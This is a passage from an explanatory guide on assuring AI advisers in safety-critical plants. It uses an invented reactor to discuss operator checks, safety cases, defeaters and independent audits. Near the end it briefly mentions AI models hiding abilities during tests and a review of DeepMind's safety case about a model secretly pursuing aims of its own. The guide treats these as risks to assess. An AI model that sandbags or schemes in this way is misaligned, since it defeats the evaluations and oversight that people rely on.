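| Competence | Regular practice at choosing the feed rate without the adviser | Operators can't say what feed they would have chosen |
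| Authority to refuse | One operator can refuse without a supervisor's consent | Refusals at night wait until morning |
| No penalty for refusing | Managers do not count refusals against anyone | Only refusals require a written reason |

The last row covers small burdens as well as formal penalties. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested labels and were less likely to correct a wrong one when the correction took extra effort. If accepting a recommendation takes one click and refusing takes a form, the software encourages operators to accept.

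Managers also need to expect many unnecessary refusals. If the reactor's operators behaved like the doctors in the simulated ward, they would refuse about 58 harmless recommendations a year and stop a dangerous one about every six years, or roughly 350 unnecessary refusals for each useful one. A manager who judged operators by their refusals would see almost only mistakes, and might discourage them from refusing a dangerous recommendation. Adelard therefore wants operators to challenge the system whenever they feel it is necessary, even if an investigation then finds no fault.

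Asking for the operator's own feed rate before showing the adviser's can protect independent judgement. Zhang and colleagues report that such methods are effective but that users dislike them. Reserving the method for larger changes would limit the annoyance. EngX, the online community of Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology, warns that if everything requires approval, approvals become routine and then a risk in themselves. It suggests giving the reviewer a short summary of the proposed action, the main inputs, the reason, what happens next and how to undo the action. For the reactor, the last item has to cover what cannot be undone.

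### Testing the check with inserted errors

Showing operators bad recommendations is the surest way to find out whether they catch them. Airport security tests screeners this way by adding images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags. At the reactor, the software could occasionally replace a genuine recommendation with one known to be bad. If the operator accepted it, the software would block the change and explain that it was a test.

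The errors in the tests have to resemble those that would reach an operator. A program already rejects any feed above 4.8 kg/min, so testing an operator with a recommendation of 40 would not be useful. A better test would be a recommendation of 4.6 kg/min when the coolant flow is low or the reagent is stronger than usual. Some recommendations should omit a fact, as the pilots' software omitted the traffic. The tests should also include unusual but correct recommendations, since an operator who rejected everything would catch every error.

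Suppose operators catch 18 of 20 inserted errors. That looks like 90%, but the 95% interval runs from about 68% to 99%. The lower end is the catch rate at which 18 or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which 18 or fewer would be equally unlikely. The difference matters to the trip, if the target is still one overheating in 10,000 years from this cause:

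| Dangerous recommendations caught | Demands on the trip a year | Trip may fail on at most |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.002 | 1 demand in 20 |
| 90% | 0.02 | 1 demand in 200 |
| 83%, as in the simulated ward | 0.034 | 1 demand in 340 |
| 68% | 0.064 | 1 demand in 640 |
| None | 0.2 | 1 demand in 2,000 |

The company should design for the 68% catch rate. To claim with 95% confidence that operators catch at least 90%, it would need them to succeed in 29 of 29 tests, or 45 of 46.

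At one test a month, 29 tests take almost two and a half years. Testing more often makes bad recommendations seem common, so operators become more watchful than usual. A simulator can supply more cases, including ones too dangerous to stage at the plant. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) describes a suitable design, in which one group of participants runs a simulated formaldehyde plant with AI suggestions and the other works from procedures alone. The company could run frequent tests on a simulator to find out which errors operators miss, and rare, unannounced tests at work to check that they catch errors at the same rate there.

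Operators should know that tests happen, though not when, and managers should not use the results to punish anyone. The tests should cover night shifts and every operator, because 20 tests of one alert person are little evidence of how the others would perform. The action record must mark each test, or a later reader will count it as a real mistake by the adviser.

### From advice to control in Google's data centres

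Google's data-centre cooling is an early example of a system that stopped requiring an operator's approval. In 2016, Google and its AI company DeepMind reported that machine-learning recommendations had cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%. Operators reviewed and carried out the recommendations, but found this took too much effort. In 2018, DeepMind announced that the AI was controlling the cooling directly in several data centres. Every five minutes, it read thousands of sensors, predicted the effect of many combinations of settings, and chose the one that should use the least energy within the safety limits.

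DeepMind listed eight safeguards:

- continuous monitoring for violations of the safety limits
- automatic transfer to a neutral state if a violation occurred
- gradual transfer, to avoid sudden changes
- two separate checks of each action, by the AI system and by the local controls
- constant communication between the AI and the data centre
- estimates of uncertainty, so that the system discarded actions with low confidence
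- conventional rules as a backup
- an operator's power to take back control at any time

DeepMind reported average energy savings of about 30% under direct AI control. In 2022, researchers from Google and DeepMind described live trials with Trane Technologies, a supplier of building controls, that saved about 9% and 13% at two other facilities. All these figures came from the companies themselves. By then, members of the original project had founded Phaidra, a company that sells AI control of industrial plants.

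Cooling a data centre suited this step because ordinary controls could take over if the AI performed badly. At the reactor, the same step would remove more than one safeguard, because an operator limits both what the adviser can do and how often it can act. A controller that acts every five minutes makes about 105,000 decisions a year. If 1 in 1,000 were dangerous, the trip would have to fail on no more than about one demand in a million, a stricter requirement than the highest safety integrity level sets. Many of those decisions would change little or nothing, so the true rate might be much lower, but the company would have to show that. EngX recommends limiting the size and speed of changes because an automatic system can repeat a mistake before anyone notices.

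A company planning such a step might point out that operators accepted 198 of the last 200 recommendations. That record could mean that the adviser is excellent or that the operators had stopped checking. If the same operators had also accepted 6 of 20 inserted errors, their 198 approvals would be poor evidence that the adviser can work without them.

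## Building the safety case

The company that runs the invented reactor now has a hazard analysis, a validity range, a record of the adviser's past errors, a trip and tests of its operators. Its safety case has to show that these together make it acceptably safe to act on the adviser's recommendations. Engineers write the argument from the top down, splitting the main claim into smaller claims until evidence, such as a test result, can support each one directly.

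### The reactor's argument

Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, describes *Goal Structuring Notation* (GSN) as the most common way to draw such an argument. GSN calls a claim a *goal* and a piece of evidence a *solution*. A *strategy* states how a goal divides into smaller goals, *context* fixes what the words in a goal mean, and an *assumption* is something the argument relies on without proving it. Engineers normally draw these as boxes joined by arrows. A first draft for the reactor, with invented figures, looks like this in text:

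- G1 (goal): Acting on the adviser's recommendations at this reactor is acceptably safe.
  - C1 (context): The adviser is version 3.2, used within its validity range.
  - C2 (context): "Acceptably safe" means that recommendations overheat the vessel no more than once in 10,000 years, and that the remaining risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).
  - C3 (context): The hazards are those in the company's hazard list.
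  - S1 (strategy): Multiply the yearly number of dangerous recommendations by the chance that the operator misses one and the chance that the trip fails.
  - A1 (assumption): These failures are independent of one another.
  - G2 (goal): Recommendations are bounded. A separate program blocks any feed above 4.8 kg/min, and at most 1 in 1,000 of the remaining recommendations is dangerous.
    - Sn1 (solution): Tests of the program and the adviser.
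  - G3 (goal): The operator's check is effective. Operators reject at least 68% of dangerous recommendations.
    - Sn2 (solution): They caught 18 of 20 inserted errors.
  - G4 (goal): Protection is independent. The trip shares no sensor, wiring or software with the adviser, keeps the vessel at or below 100 °C when it works, and fails on at most 1 demand in 640.
    - Sn3 (solution): Inspection of the wiring and full tests of the trip.

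At these rates, recommendations would overheat the vessel once in 10,000 years on average, which just meets the target. But C2 also includes the claim that the risk is ALARP, and nothing below G1 supports it. Such gaps are easier to see in a diagram than in 300 pages of prose. To fill this one, the company needs to add the goal that no other safeguard is reasonably practicable, supported by a list of the safeguards it considered and its reasons for rejecting them.

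The safety case must also claim that the hazard list and the action records are complete. Hawkins would keep both claims out of the main argument, which he reserves for claims with a direct role in the causal chain that leads to the hazard. These two have no such role, so they belong in separate *confidence arguments*, which give reasons to trust one element of the main argument. GSN marks that element with a black square called an *assurance claim point*. At the reactor, one square would sit on C3 and lead to evidence about who carried out the hazard analysis and how. Another would sit on Sn2, because the test results can be trusted only as far as the records that contain them. Hawkins warns that mixing the two kinds of argument often produces a long, rambling safety case in which readers lose track of how the system controls the risk.

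*Claims-Arguments-Evidence* (CAE) has fewer elements. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes its argument as a rule that connects evidence or smaller claims to the claim they support. For G1, the rule would be "If the three failures are independent, multiplying their rates gives the yearly number of overheatings." An author using GSN can write "argue over each safeguard" as the strategy and never explain why those safeguards are enough. CAE has a separate element for that explanation. Either notation can still present a bad argument neatly. Hawkins thinks the existing notations are adequate and that people need to develop safety cases better.

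### What the action records can support

| Claim | What the records can show | What needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards identified | An event that is missing from the hazard list | That nothing else is missing |
| Recommendations bounded | Whether any recommendation above the cap reached an operator | That at most 1 in 1,000 is dangerous |
| Operator's check effective | Which inserted errors operators caught, and how quickly they accepted other recommendations | How they would respond to a genuine dangerous recommendation, expected about once in five years |
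| Protection independent | Disagreement between the trip's sensor and the control sensor | That the trip shuts the feed and shares no parts with the adviser |
| Records complete | Fields that are empty or that someone filled in late | That every feed change has a record, which only the valve's own log can show |

The records can refute claims much more easily than they can support them. One recorded recommendation of 5.0 kg/min would refute the claim about the cap, but 200 recorded recommendations below the cap don't prove that the program would have blocked one above it.

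The second row is the most troublesome because a year without a dangerous recommendation supports a rate of about 1 in 67, not 1 in 1,000. At that rate, the trip would have to fail on no more than about 1 demand in 9,500, rather than 1 in 640. A cautious company would start with a trip that meets the stricter requirement and relax it only if later evidence allowed.

### Attacking a claim and repairing it

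Engineers strengthen a safety case by looking for defeaters. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three types. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason why the claim is false, an *undermining* defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, and an *undercutting* defeater is a reason to doubt that the claim follows from the evidence.

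G4 includes the claim that the trip keeps the vessel at or below 100 °C. All three types apply to it:

| Type | Defeater | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | At 4.6 kg/min the vessel holds 6.9 kg of unreacted reagent and can reach 100.45 °C after a trip | Fit a valve that shuts within one minute, which lowers the peak to 99.95 °C |
| Undermining | The testers relied on the valve's position signal, which can show "shut" while the valve leaks | Repeat the tests with a flow meter |
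| Undercutting | The tests show that the trip acts at 95 °C, but this protects the vessel only if it warms by no more than 0.5 °C a minute; without cooling it warms by 2.3 °C | Add a second trip that shuts the feed when the coolant stops flowing |

The repaired claim is narrower: "If the vessel holds no more than 7 kg of unreacted reagent, the two trips keep it at or below 100 °C." That condition conflicts with G2, though neither claim looks wrong by itself. The program allows a feed of 4.8 kg/min, at which the vessel holds 7.2 kg, so the company has to lower the feed cap to 4.6 kg/min. The safety case also needs a goal for the device that blocks the feed to a cold vessel, where reagent accumulates.

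Even then, the peak of 99.95 °C leaves a margin of only 0.05 °C, which an error of 0.1 kg in the estimate of unreacted reagent would use up. The company should lower the trip's setting or improve the estimate before it relies on the claim.

Assurance 2.0, a version of the safety case method, makes this kind of attack compulsory. Its manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), keeps the structure of claims, arguments and evidence but calls for a systematic, recorded search for defeaters. It also calls for deductive steps wherever possible, so that the smaller claims guarantee the larger one. Deduction often requires a *side claim*, which *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) defines as an additional justification or assumption behind a step. The reactor's multiplication needs the side claim that the failures are independent. A temperature sensor shared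 by the adviser, the operator's screen and the trip would defeat this side claim.

The team has to resolve every defeater, either by gathering evidence that refutes it or by accepting that it is right and changing the argument or the system. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), a safety case is incomplete until the team has either dismissed each defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends that teams write down their reasons and assumptions, especially when they dismiss a defeater, so that reviewers can check the decision. It also warns of defeaters that merely inflate confidence. For example, refuting "the trip might fail if a meteorite hits it" would not strengthen the reactor's case.

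Hawkins wants developers to challenge each level of the argument as they write it, instead of leaving this to a reviewer at the end. In his example, an insulin pump, the hazard log listed low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. Experience with earlier pumps had shown that patients could also be allergic to the materials, so this hazard had to be added to both the log and the argument. Another challenge was that users might modify the pump, but it failed because tests had shown the pump to be tamper-proof. Hawkins would record that exchange outside the main diagram, so that later readers can see that someone considered the problem and can reopen it if the casing changes.

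Some challenges can't be answered until the system is in use. The pump's developers could not know whether patients would follow the user guide, so Hawkins calls for an *operational argument*, to be supported by training records and audits once the pump is in use. G3 also needs an operational argument, because a test with 20 inserted errors is weak evidence of how carefully operators will check after three uneventful years.

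### Trusting the AI or guarding it

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) contrasts two ways to argue that a system containing AI is safe. The *trustworthiness perspective* relies on the AI itself, after suitable training, analysis and testing. The *dependability perspective* relies on simpler components that guard the AI, and assumes as little as possible about the AI's behaviour. Engineers need a near-complete understanding of any critical component. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this infeasible for machine learning, so they favour the dependability perspective. Although they treat the two perspectives as ends of a spectrum, their position is close to Winther and Fredriksen's "safe use of AI".

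The reactor example shows why a pure version of the dependability perspective can be impractical. If the company gave the adviser no credit, it would have to assume that all 200 recommendations a year were dangerous. Without credit for the operator either, the trip would have to fail on no more than 1 demand in 2 million, which is far beyond the highest safety integrity level. The company can avoid this by earning credit for another safeguard, such as a conventional program that compares every recommendation with the measured cooling capacity. That program could support much of G2, and engineers can test and analyse it in the usual way.

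A guard can only be as reliable as its information about the world. Bloomfield and Rushby call a system *assuredly guarded* if its guards use no AI. One example is a drone that a conventional navigation system keeps within a fixed block of airspace. A self-driving car is harder to guard this way, because its guard must locate pedestrians and may need machine learning to do so. The reactor's temperature trip needs only a thermometer. But if the company added a guard that used a learned estimate of the unreacted reagent, that guard would depend on AI too, and the safety case could not rely on it as heavily.

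Bloomfield and Rushby see value even in imperfect guards. Nuclear plants often have an operating control system, a limitation system that brings the plant back within a safe envelope, and a shutdown system with the highest assurance. The limitation system reduces how often the shutdown system has to act, even if nobody can prove by how much. But Bloomfield and Rushby call it naive to multiply the failure rates of two diverse AI systems, because some situations are hard and may cause both to fail.

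Test results also support stronger predictions when engineers already understand the device. After a run of tests without failure, and with no other information, the best prediction is an even chance that the same number of further tests will also succeed. Two hundred good recommendations from an opaque adviser therefore give only an even chance that the next 200 will all be good. But if engineers are already 95% confident from design and analysis that a device has no faults, they can expect about ten times as many further uses without failure as there were successful tests. Fifty successful tests of a well-understood trip could therefore support confidence in the next 500 demands.

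### AMLAS, SACE and the BIG argument

A company that gives the AI some credit in its safety case needs a way to justify it. The University of York has published three methods that fit together. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) covers the machine-learning component, and SACE covers the whole autonomous system. The BIG argument ("balanced, integrated and grounded") adds an overarching ethical argument and a counterpart to AMLAS for general-purpose models.

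Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, summarise AMLAS as six stages. For the reactor's adviser, they would require roughly this:

| Stage | What the company has to justify |
|---|---|
| Scoping | How the adviser could contribute to each hazard |
| Safety requirements | That the requirements for the model follow from those hazards, such as a limit on errors in the predicted peak |
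| Data management | That the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, with enough cases of warm coolant |
| Model learning | That the choice of model and training serves the requirements |
| Verification | That the model meets them on data kept out of training |
| Deployment | That it still meets them with the plant's real sensors and operators |

The most useful practice is tracing each requirement back to a hazard. Habli and colleagues illustrate this with a satellite that detects wildfires. One hazard is that the emergency services miss a fire, so the system has to detect 95% of active fires in its images, locate them to within 200 metres and report them within three hours of their start. Another is that crews go to a fire that doesn't exist, so false alerts must not exceed the current service's average of 52 a month. A developer who reported only "96% accuracy" would not address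 the location, the delay or the false alerts.

SACE starts earlier, from the concept of the system. Its eight stages cover the operating context, hazardous scenarios, a concept of safe operation, safety requirements, design, hazardous failures, operation outside the intended context, and verification. Hawkins and colleagues revised the verification stage in version 1.1, dated July 2026. SACE covers only the work before deployment and assumes that "sufficiently safe" has already been defined. It is written for systems that can decide without direct human control. The reactor's adviser is not such a system, but the company could still use most of the stages. It would need all of them if it connected the adviser to the valve.

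The BIG argument includes an ethics argument, which has to show that benefits, residual risks and limits on people's autonomy are distributed fairly among everyone affected, and that no group bears only risk. The company earns more from a faster reactor feed, but an overheated vessel could injure its operators and neighbours. A safety case that covered only the reactor's temperatures would not address this imbalance. Habli and colleagues admit that methods for turning ethical principles into concrete requirements are scarce.

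Lee and colleagues (2026) looked at how people write safety cases for AI in practice. They reviewed 112 studies, most of which support conditional claims with test results, and found three common weaknesses:

- Many claims compare the AI with a baseline without establishing how safe the baseline is.
- Many cases do not say how independent, recent or reproducible the evidence has to be.
- No more than about 10% of the studies link their claims to monitoring after deployment.

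Their templates therefore require an author to state any threshold or comparison, the quality criteria for evidence, and the events that trigger a new review. They also sort claims by what makes them true. "The adviser is no more dangerous than our operators were without it" is a comparative claim, which means little unless the company knows how often its unaided operators made dangerous changes. "The adviser is safe between 78 and 85 °C" depends on the temperature staying within those limits. "The adviser cannot move the valve" depends on a design restriction, which engineers can check by inspecting the connections. The worked case study is an AI system for evaluating government tenders, so the templates still need to be tested on a system that can injure people.

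### The AI Clinician

*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician, which recommends treatment for sepsis. The system was trained by reinforcement learning on past intensive-care records, with a reward when a patient survived for 90 days. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes how, for every four-hour period, it assigns the patient to one of 750 states and suggests doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure.

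Experts first defined four hazardous decisions, in which a doctor gives too much or too little of one of two treatments. The researchers then counted how often doctors had made these decisions across 984,269 data points from past patients.

| Hazardous decision | How often doctors made it when it was possible |
|---|---|
| Little or no fluid and no vasopressor, despite low blood pressure | 54% of 29,089 |
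| The maximum vasopressor dose, despite high blood pressure | 2.5% of 118,869 |
| No fluid, despite low blood pressure and signs of low blood volume | 54% of 661 |
| The maximum fluid dose, despite normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid | 37% of 9,409 |

The AI Clinician recommended fewer hazardous decisions than the doctors had made in three of the four categories. In the other category, shown in the third row, the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers then retrained the AI with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous decision, a figure they found by trial and error. The doctors had made 21,489 hazardous decisions, while the original AI would have made 20,079 and the retrained one 18,929, or 12% fewer than the doctors.

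That is a modest improvement for a model explicitly instructed to avoid these decisions. A penalty discourages a decision without forbidding it, and 1.9% of the retrained model's recommendations were still hazardous by the researchers' own definition. That definition uses simple thresholds, so a conventional program acting as a guard could have flagged every hazardous recommendation. The guard would need exceptions, though, because some patients with brain injuries are meant to have high blood pressure.

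The same exceptions weaken the comparison with doctors. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that some doctors probably made these decisions knowingly, and that the data may include dying patients whose low blood pressure the staff had chosen not to treat. There is also no agreed threshold for "low" or "high" blood pressure. The 2022 study did not assess patients' outcomes after safe and unsafe decisions, and it left AMLAS's stages on data management and deployment to other work. It is much stronger evidence that developers can turn clinical hazards into tests for a model than that the model is safer than a doctor.

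The list of four hazards also missed sudden jumps between doses that are acceptable separately, because each hazard concerns a single dose. Habli and colleagues describe tests in which a sepsis model recommended large jumps in vasopressor dose in 35% of 2,160 cases, compared with 3% for doctors. Retraining cut this to 8%, still more than twice the doctors' rate. Missing data can create another hazard. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis* points out that electronic records omit some fluid losses, so an AI may recommend more fluid when the doctor can see that the patient is already waterlogged.

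Later experiments, such as the one in the simulated ward, studied doctors' responses rather than old records. A more recent review, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, reports that most of the evidence on fluid treatment in sepsis is still retrospective. According to the review, decision support is appropriate at this stage, but unsupervised use needs stronger evidence.

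### Confirmation bias and paperwork

Leveson, the developer of STPA, has long criticised safety cases. Hawkins summarises her objections as confirmation bias, assurance added after the design is finished, and paperwork. *Confirmation bias* is the tendency to look for evidence for a conclusion already reached. A team whose task is to show that the reactor is safe will naturally collect successful trip tests, and may never ask what happens in a cold vessel. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research showing that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a case free of this bias.

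The regulator may come to share the bias. In a 2014 mailing-list discussion of a newspaper article, *NYTimes*, Andrew Rae recalled Leveson's suggestion that a safety case draws regulators into the applicant's way of thinking when they should act as adversaries. Peter Ladkin asked in reply why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs didn't have the same problem. His question is fair, but it isn't evidence that those engineers avoid the problem.

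The best-known failure of a safety case is the one for the Nimrod aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave's review, which Hawkins quotes, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the key dangers. MIT Energy Initiative's *risk management in the oil and gas industry* says that the accident report cited the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the loss, through a culture of paper safety. Hawkins, however, points to the review's finding that the aircraft would not have been lost if its safety case had been prepared with proper skill and care. By that finding, the fault lay more in the quality of the work than in the method. Still, if competent organisations can apply the method this badly, it needs some safeguard against poor work.

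Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who have all worked on York's safety case methods, deny that safety cases always come at the end of development but accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern. One remedy is to begin with the hazards. A team that asks "How could the vessel pass 100 °C?" is more likely to think of the cold vessel than one that asks "Why is the reactor safe?" Recording defeaters also helps, provided that someone has a reason to find serious ones. Developers can attack their own case, but they have the same blind spots as when they wrote it, so Hawkins also requires review by people who did not help to write it. An outsider may know of a failure at another plant or notice an assumption that the team never wrote down.

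It is largely unsettled whether safety cases reduce accidents. Habli and colleagues acknowledge criticism that robust evidence for safety cases as a regulatory approach is lacking, and say that organisations adopt them because they seem sensible. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins add that most other safety activities have not been shown to be effective and worth their cost either. That is true, but it does not justify safety cases, and all of these activities should be studied.

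It would take a long time to tell from accident counts alone whether safety cases reduce accidents. If 100 plants each had a major accident once in 1,000 years on average, and safety cases halved that rate, the expected number of accidents over 20 years would fall from two to one. Even without any improvement, there would be a 41% chance of seeing one or none. Equipment, inspection and training also change over 20 years, so even a clear fall would be hard to attribute to safety cases.

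Researchers could more easily test whether a safety case helps people find faults. They could put known errors into several versions of the reactor's design, give some teams a structured argument and others ordinary documents, and count the errors each team finds. This trial would not directly measure whether safety cases prevent accidents. Calculated confidence scores cannot replace such a trial. NASA (2016) reviewed methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments and knew of little evidence that any would give trustworthy results in practice. Their proponents usually offered an example with a plausible answer instead of a controlled experiment.

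### General-purpose models

A safety case covers a specific use in a specific environment, but a general-purpose model has no fixed use or environment. Its developer may not know whether a customer will use it to write poetry or to advise on a reactor. Lee and colleagues add that its behaviour depends on the prompt and the tools around it, and that people discover many of its abilities only after training. A traditional safety case starts from a specification, which for such a model would have to describe abilities that nobody has found yet.

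Developers of the most capable models have responded with safety cases about what their models can do. Such a case might claim that the model is unable to cause an unacceptable outcome, or that controls would stop it from doing so. Habli and colleagues think these arguments have a role, because some behaviour, such as hiding abilities during tests, is a concern in any setting. But they describe this research as early-stage and not yet independently scrutinised.

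The BIG argument therefore connects the two kinds of case: the developer's, about the model's general capabilities, and the company's, about its use at the plant. For a reactor adviser built on a general-purpose model, the most dependable claims would be about the company's own system: the model is not connected to the valve, a separate program checks every number, and the supplier cannot replace the model without the company's agreement. The objection still applies where safety depends on the model's judgement in situations that nobody has listed, a problem that narrowing the use avoids but does not solve.

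### Safety cases drafted by language models

Safety cases run to hundreds of pages, so researchers have tried using language models for parts of the work. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026) cites experiments with models that carry out a HAZOP, propose defeaters, or write a safety case for Baidu's Apollo self-driving system. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) uses a model to review a GSN case. It converts review criteria into formal rules and prompts the model with them to find problems and suggest corrections.

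Finding defeaters is probably a safer use of a model than writing the supporting argument. If a model proposes ten defeaters and seven are irrelevant, an engineer loses an hour rejecting them and may gain three good ones, whereas one wrong paragraph in a ten-paragraph supporting argument can go unnoticed. A model instructed to show that the reactor is safe would also automate the confirmation bias that worries Leveson, and produce paperwork like the Nimrod safety case much faster.

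Before using a model as a reviewer, the company could test it on versions of the reactor's case with known faults. One version might keep the 4.8 kg/min cap alongside the 7 kg limit on unreacted reagent. A model that only checks whether every goal has a solution would approve this version. To find the contradiction, the model has to calculate how much reagent the vessel holds at that feed rate. The test should also include sound cases, because a model that objects to everything would catch every fault without being able to tell faulty cases from sound ones.

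## Carrying out an independent audit

The company that runs the invented reactor wrote its own safety case and keeps its own action records. An *independent auditor* checks whether the safety case and the records can be trusted. The auditor is a person or organisation that the developer does not control and that has no stake in the result. At the reactor, the auditor must be independent of both the plant's owner and the supplier of the AI adviser. British engineers usually call this person an independent safety assessor (ISA), and the ISA Working Group, run by four British engineering bodies, publishes guidance on the job.

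### Three kinds of audit

| Object of the audit | Work at the reactor | Strongest conclusion it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Management system | Check whether staff followed the procedures for training, updates and record-keeping | The company did what its procedures require, whether or not they are good ones |
| Safety case | Check whether the hazards are complete and the evidence supports the claims | The argument holds for adviser 3.2, provided that the evidence is accurate |
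| Product | Test the adviser, the trips and the feed valve | These parts worked in these tests |

People easily mistake one kind of audit for another. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Assessment of Change Safety Cases* (2021), a guide for regulators, covers only the safety case. Separate checks cover whether the applicant followed its own approved procedures. The guide also says that assessors are not responsible for verification, so for some of its checks they need only judge whether something "appears to" be right. That is reasonable for a document review, but a plant manager who sees "independently assessed" on the cover may assume that someone tested the safety trip.

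The reactor needs a safety case audit, with product tests added wherever a false piece of evidence would invalidate the argument, as it would for the trip. A management audit would also help, because good test results mean little if technicians routinely skip the calibration.

### Scope and the right to publish

The auditor and the company should agree the scope in writing before any work starts. Under the ISA Working Group's *Guidance on the Procurement of Independent Safety Assessors* (2015), the scope should state the system, its use and every exclusion. For the reactor, the scope might be "feed changes recommended by adviser 3.2, including the operator's screen, both trips, the valve and the cooling, but not start-up or cleaning". If the scope were only "adviser 3.2", the auditor could do the audit correctly without examining the valve.

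The auditor and the company also need to agree on who may publish what. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies and have the right to publish their findings. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Anthropic would keep the right to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but not to remove a finding because it was unfavourable. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a company that reserves the right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety".

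A chemical plant has good reasons to keep its recipe and the wiring of its automatic shutdown systems private, but a company could call almost anything proprietary. A workable contract would let the company remove details while the auditor publishes the number of findings, how serious they are and a note of what was removed. A third party could settle disputes. The company should also be able to correct factual errors in a draft. The ISA Working Group's *Guidance for Producing an ISA Plan for Assessing a Safety Case* (2016) lets the client comment on a report but not veto it or require changes.

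### Who pays, who appoints and who sits on whose board

For ONR's *Nuclear Safety Advice and Independent Challenge* (2023), a person is independent if they have no line responsibility for an activity, no vested interest in it and no earlier part in developing the ideas or decisions. The auditor can turn this into questions with documentary answers:

| Question | Warning sign at the reactor | What would help |
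|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | The last instalment falls due when the company accepts the report | A fixed fee, due on delivery whatever the findings |
| Who appoints and can dismiss the auditor? | The production manager, whose bonus depends on output | The board's safety director, or an insurer |
| Who sits on whose board? | A director of the adviser's supplier also sits on the auditor's board | A different auditor |
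| Who did the earlier work? | The auditor helped to write the hazard analysis | A different auditor for that part at least |

Payment is the hardest problem because the audited company usually pays the auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which covers leading AI companies, discusses the risks of this arrangement and the alternatives in an appendix. A fixed fee removes the most direct pressure, but an auditor who hopes to be rehired next year may still soften a finding. An insurer or regulator could instead choose the auditor and bill the company.

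The ISA Working Group's *Code of Practice for Independent Safety Assessors (ISAs)* (2012) asks assessors to declare and justify their independence in writing and to keep checking that they remain independent. It allows the assessor to be an independent person, department or organisation, usually with more separation for more critical systems. A colleague from another department might be independent enough to audit an AI adviser whose mistakes can only waste reagent. The reactor can injure people, so the auditor of its AI adviser should come from outside the organisation.

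Independence can conflict with competence, since the few people who understand an unusual reaction may have worked for the company that uses it. One answer is a team whose leader has no ties to the company, plus a specialist who declares their ties and has no vote on the findings. According to the ISA Working Group's *Is independence an overrated virtue?*, nobody regulates independent safety assessors in the UK, so buyers have to judge assessors' competence for themselves.

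### The hazards before the argument

It is better for an auditor to start with a drawing of the plant and independently list the ways the reactor vessel could exceed 100 °C. The auditor then compares that list with the company's hazard analysis and reads the safety case's argument last, because an auditor who starts with the safety case learns to see the reactor as the people who wrote the case do.

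Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) recommend something similar in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Google DeepMind had published an argument that one of its models could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims of its own. Six reviewers examined it for about a day a week over three months, or roughly four person-months. Each read it alone first, so that the group would not settle too early on one person's doubts. They also made their own map of possible routes to harm, and advise other reviewers to do so before seeing the developer's version.

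They had to reconstruct much of what they needed, because the published paper came without the usual engineering documents. They list six that a developer should supply:

| Document | What it would contain for the reactor |
|---|---|
| System definition | The adviser, screen, operator, sensors, trips, valve and cooling, and how they connect |
| Hazard log | Each hazard with its causes, consequences and severity, and reasons to think the list complete |
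| Risk targets | At most one overheating in 10,000 years from bad recommendations |
| Criticality classification | How serious a failure could be, and so how strict the evidence has to be |
| Verification and validation plan | Which test supports each safety requirement, and with what statistical confidence |
| Residual risk assessment | The risk left after all the safeguards, set against each target |

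If any of these is missing, the auditor should ask for it before doing detailed work. Barrett and colleagues say that with closer contact they could have sent the case back early instead of spending weeks filling its gaps.

They also want a safety case to state how long it is valid and what would invalidate it. Their reason is that DeepMind was working to improve abilities that make a model more useful, such as planning and awareness of its situation, while its safety case relied on the model lacking some of them. The case was meant to cover immediate successors for four months, but it set no measurable limit beyond which it would fail. Other organisations face a similar problem. The reactor's owner, for example, wants more output and will be tempted to raise the feed cap on which its case depends. Its safety case could state that it holds for twelve months at most, and only with adviser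 3.2, a cap of 4.6 kg/min and reagent of the usual strength. Without such limits, someone could still cite the auditor's opinion three years and two adviser versions later.

The next step is to search for defeaters. Barrett and colleagues tried to show that the system was unsafe, which counteracts the case writers' wish to show that it was safe. They also wrote *counter-cases*, which are structured arguments against the main supports of the safety case.

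Some defeaters are visible only at the plant. Suppose the auditor follows the reactor's feed pipe and finds that the valve is beside the storage tank, not the vessel. The pipe between them holds 2 kg of reagent, which drains into the vessel after the valve shuts and raises the temperature by another degree. The highest temperature after a trip is therefore 100.95 °C, not the 99.95 °C given in the repaired safety case. Every document could be internally consistent and still omit the pipe. The Civil Aviation Authority's guide allows for first-hand inspection to check that a part matches its description in the safety case.

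### How many records to check

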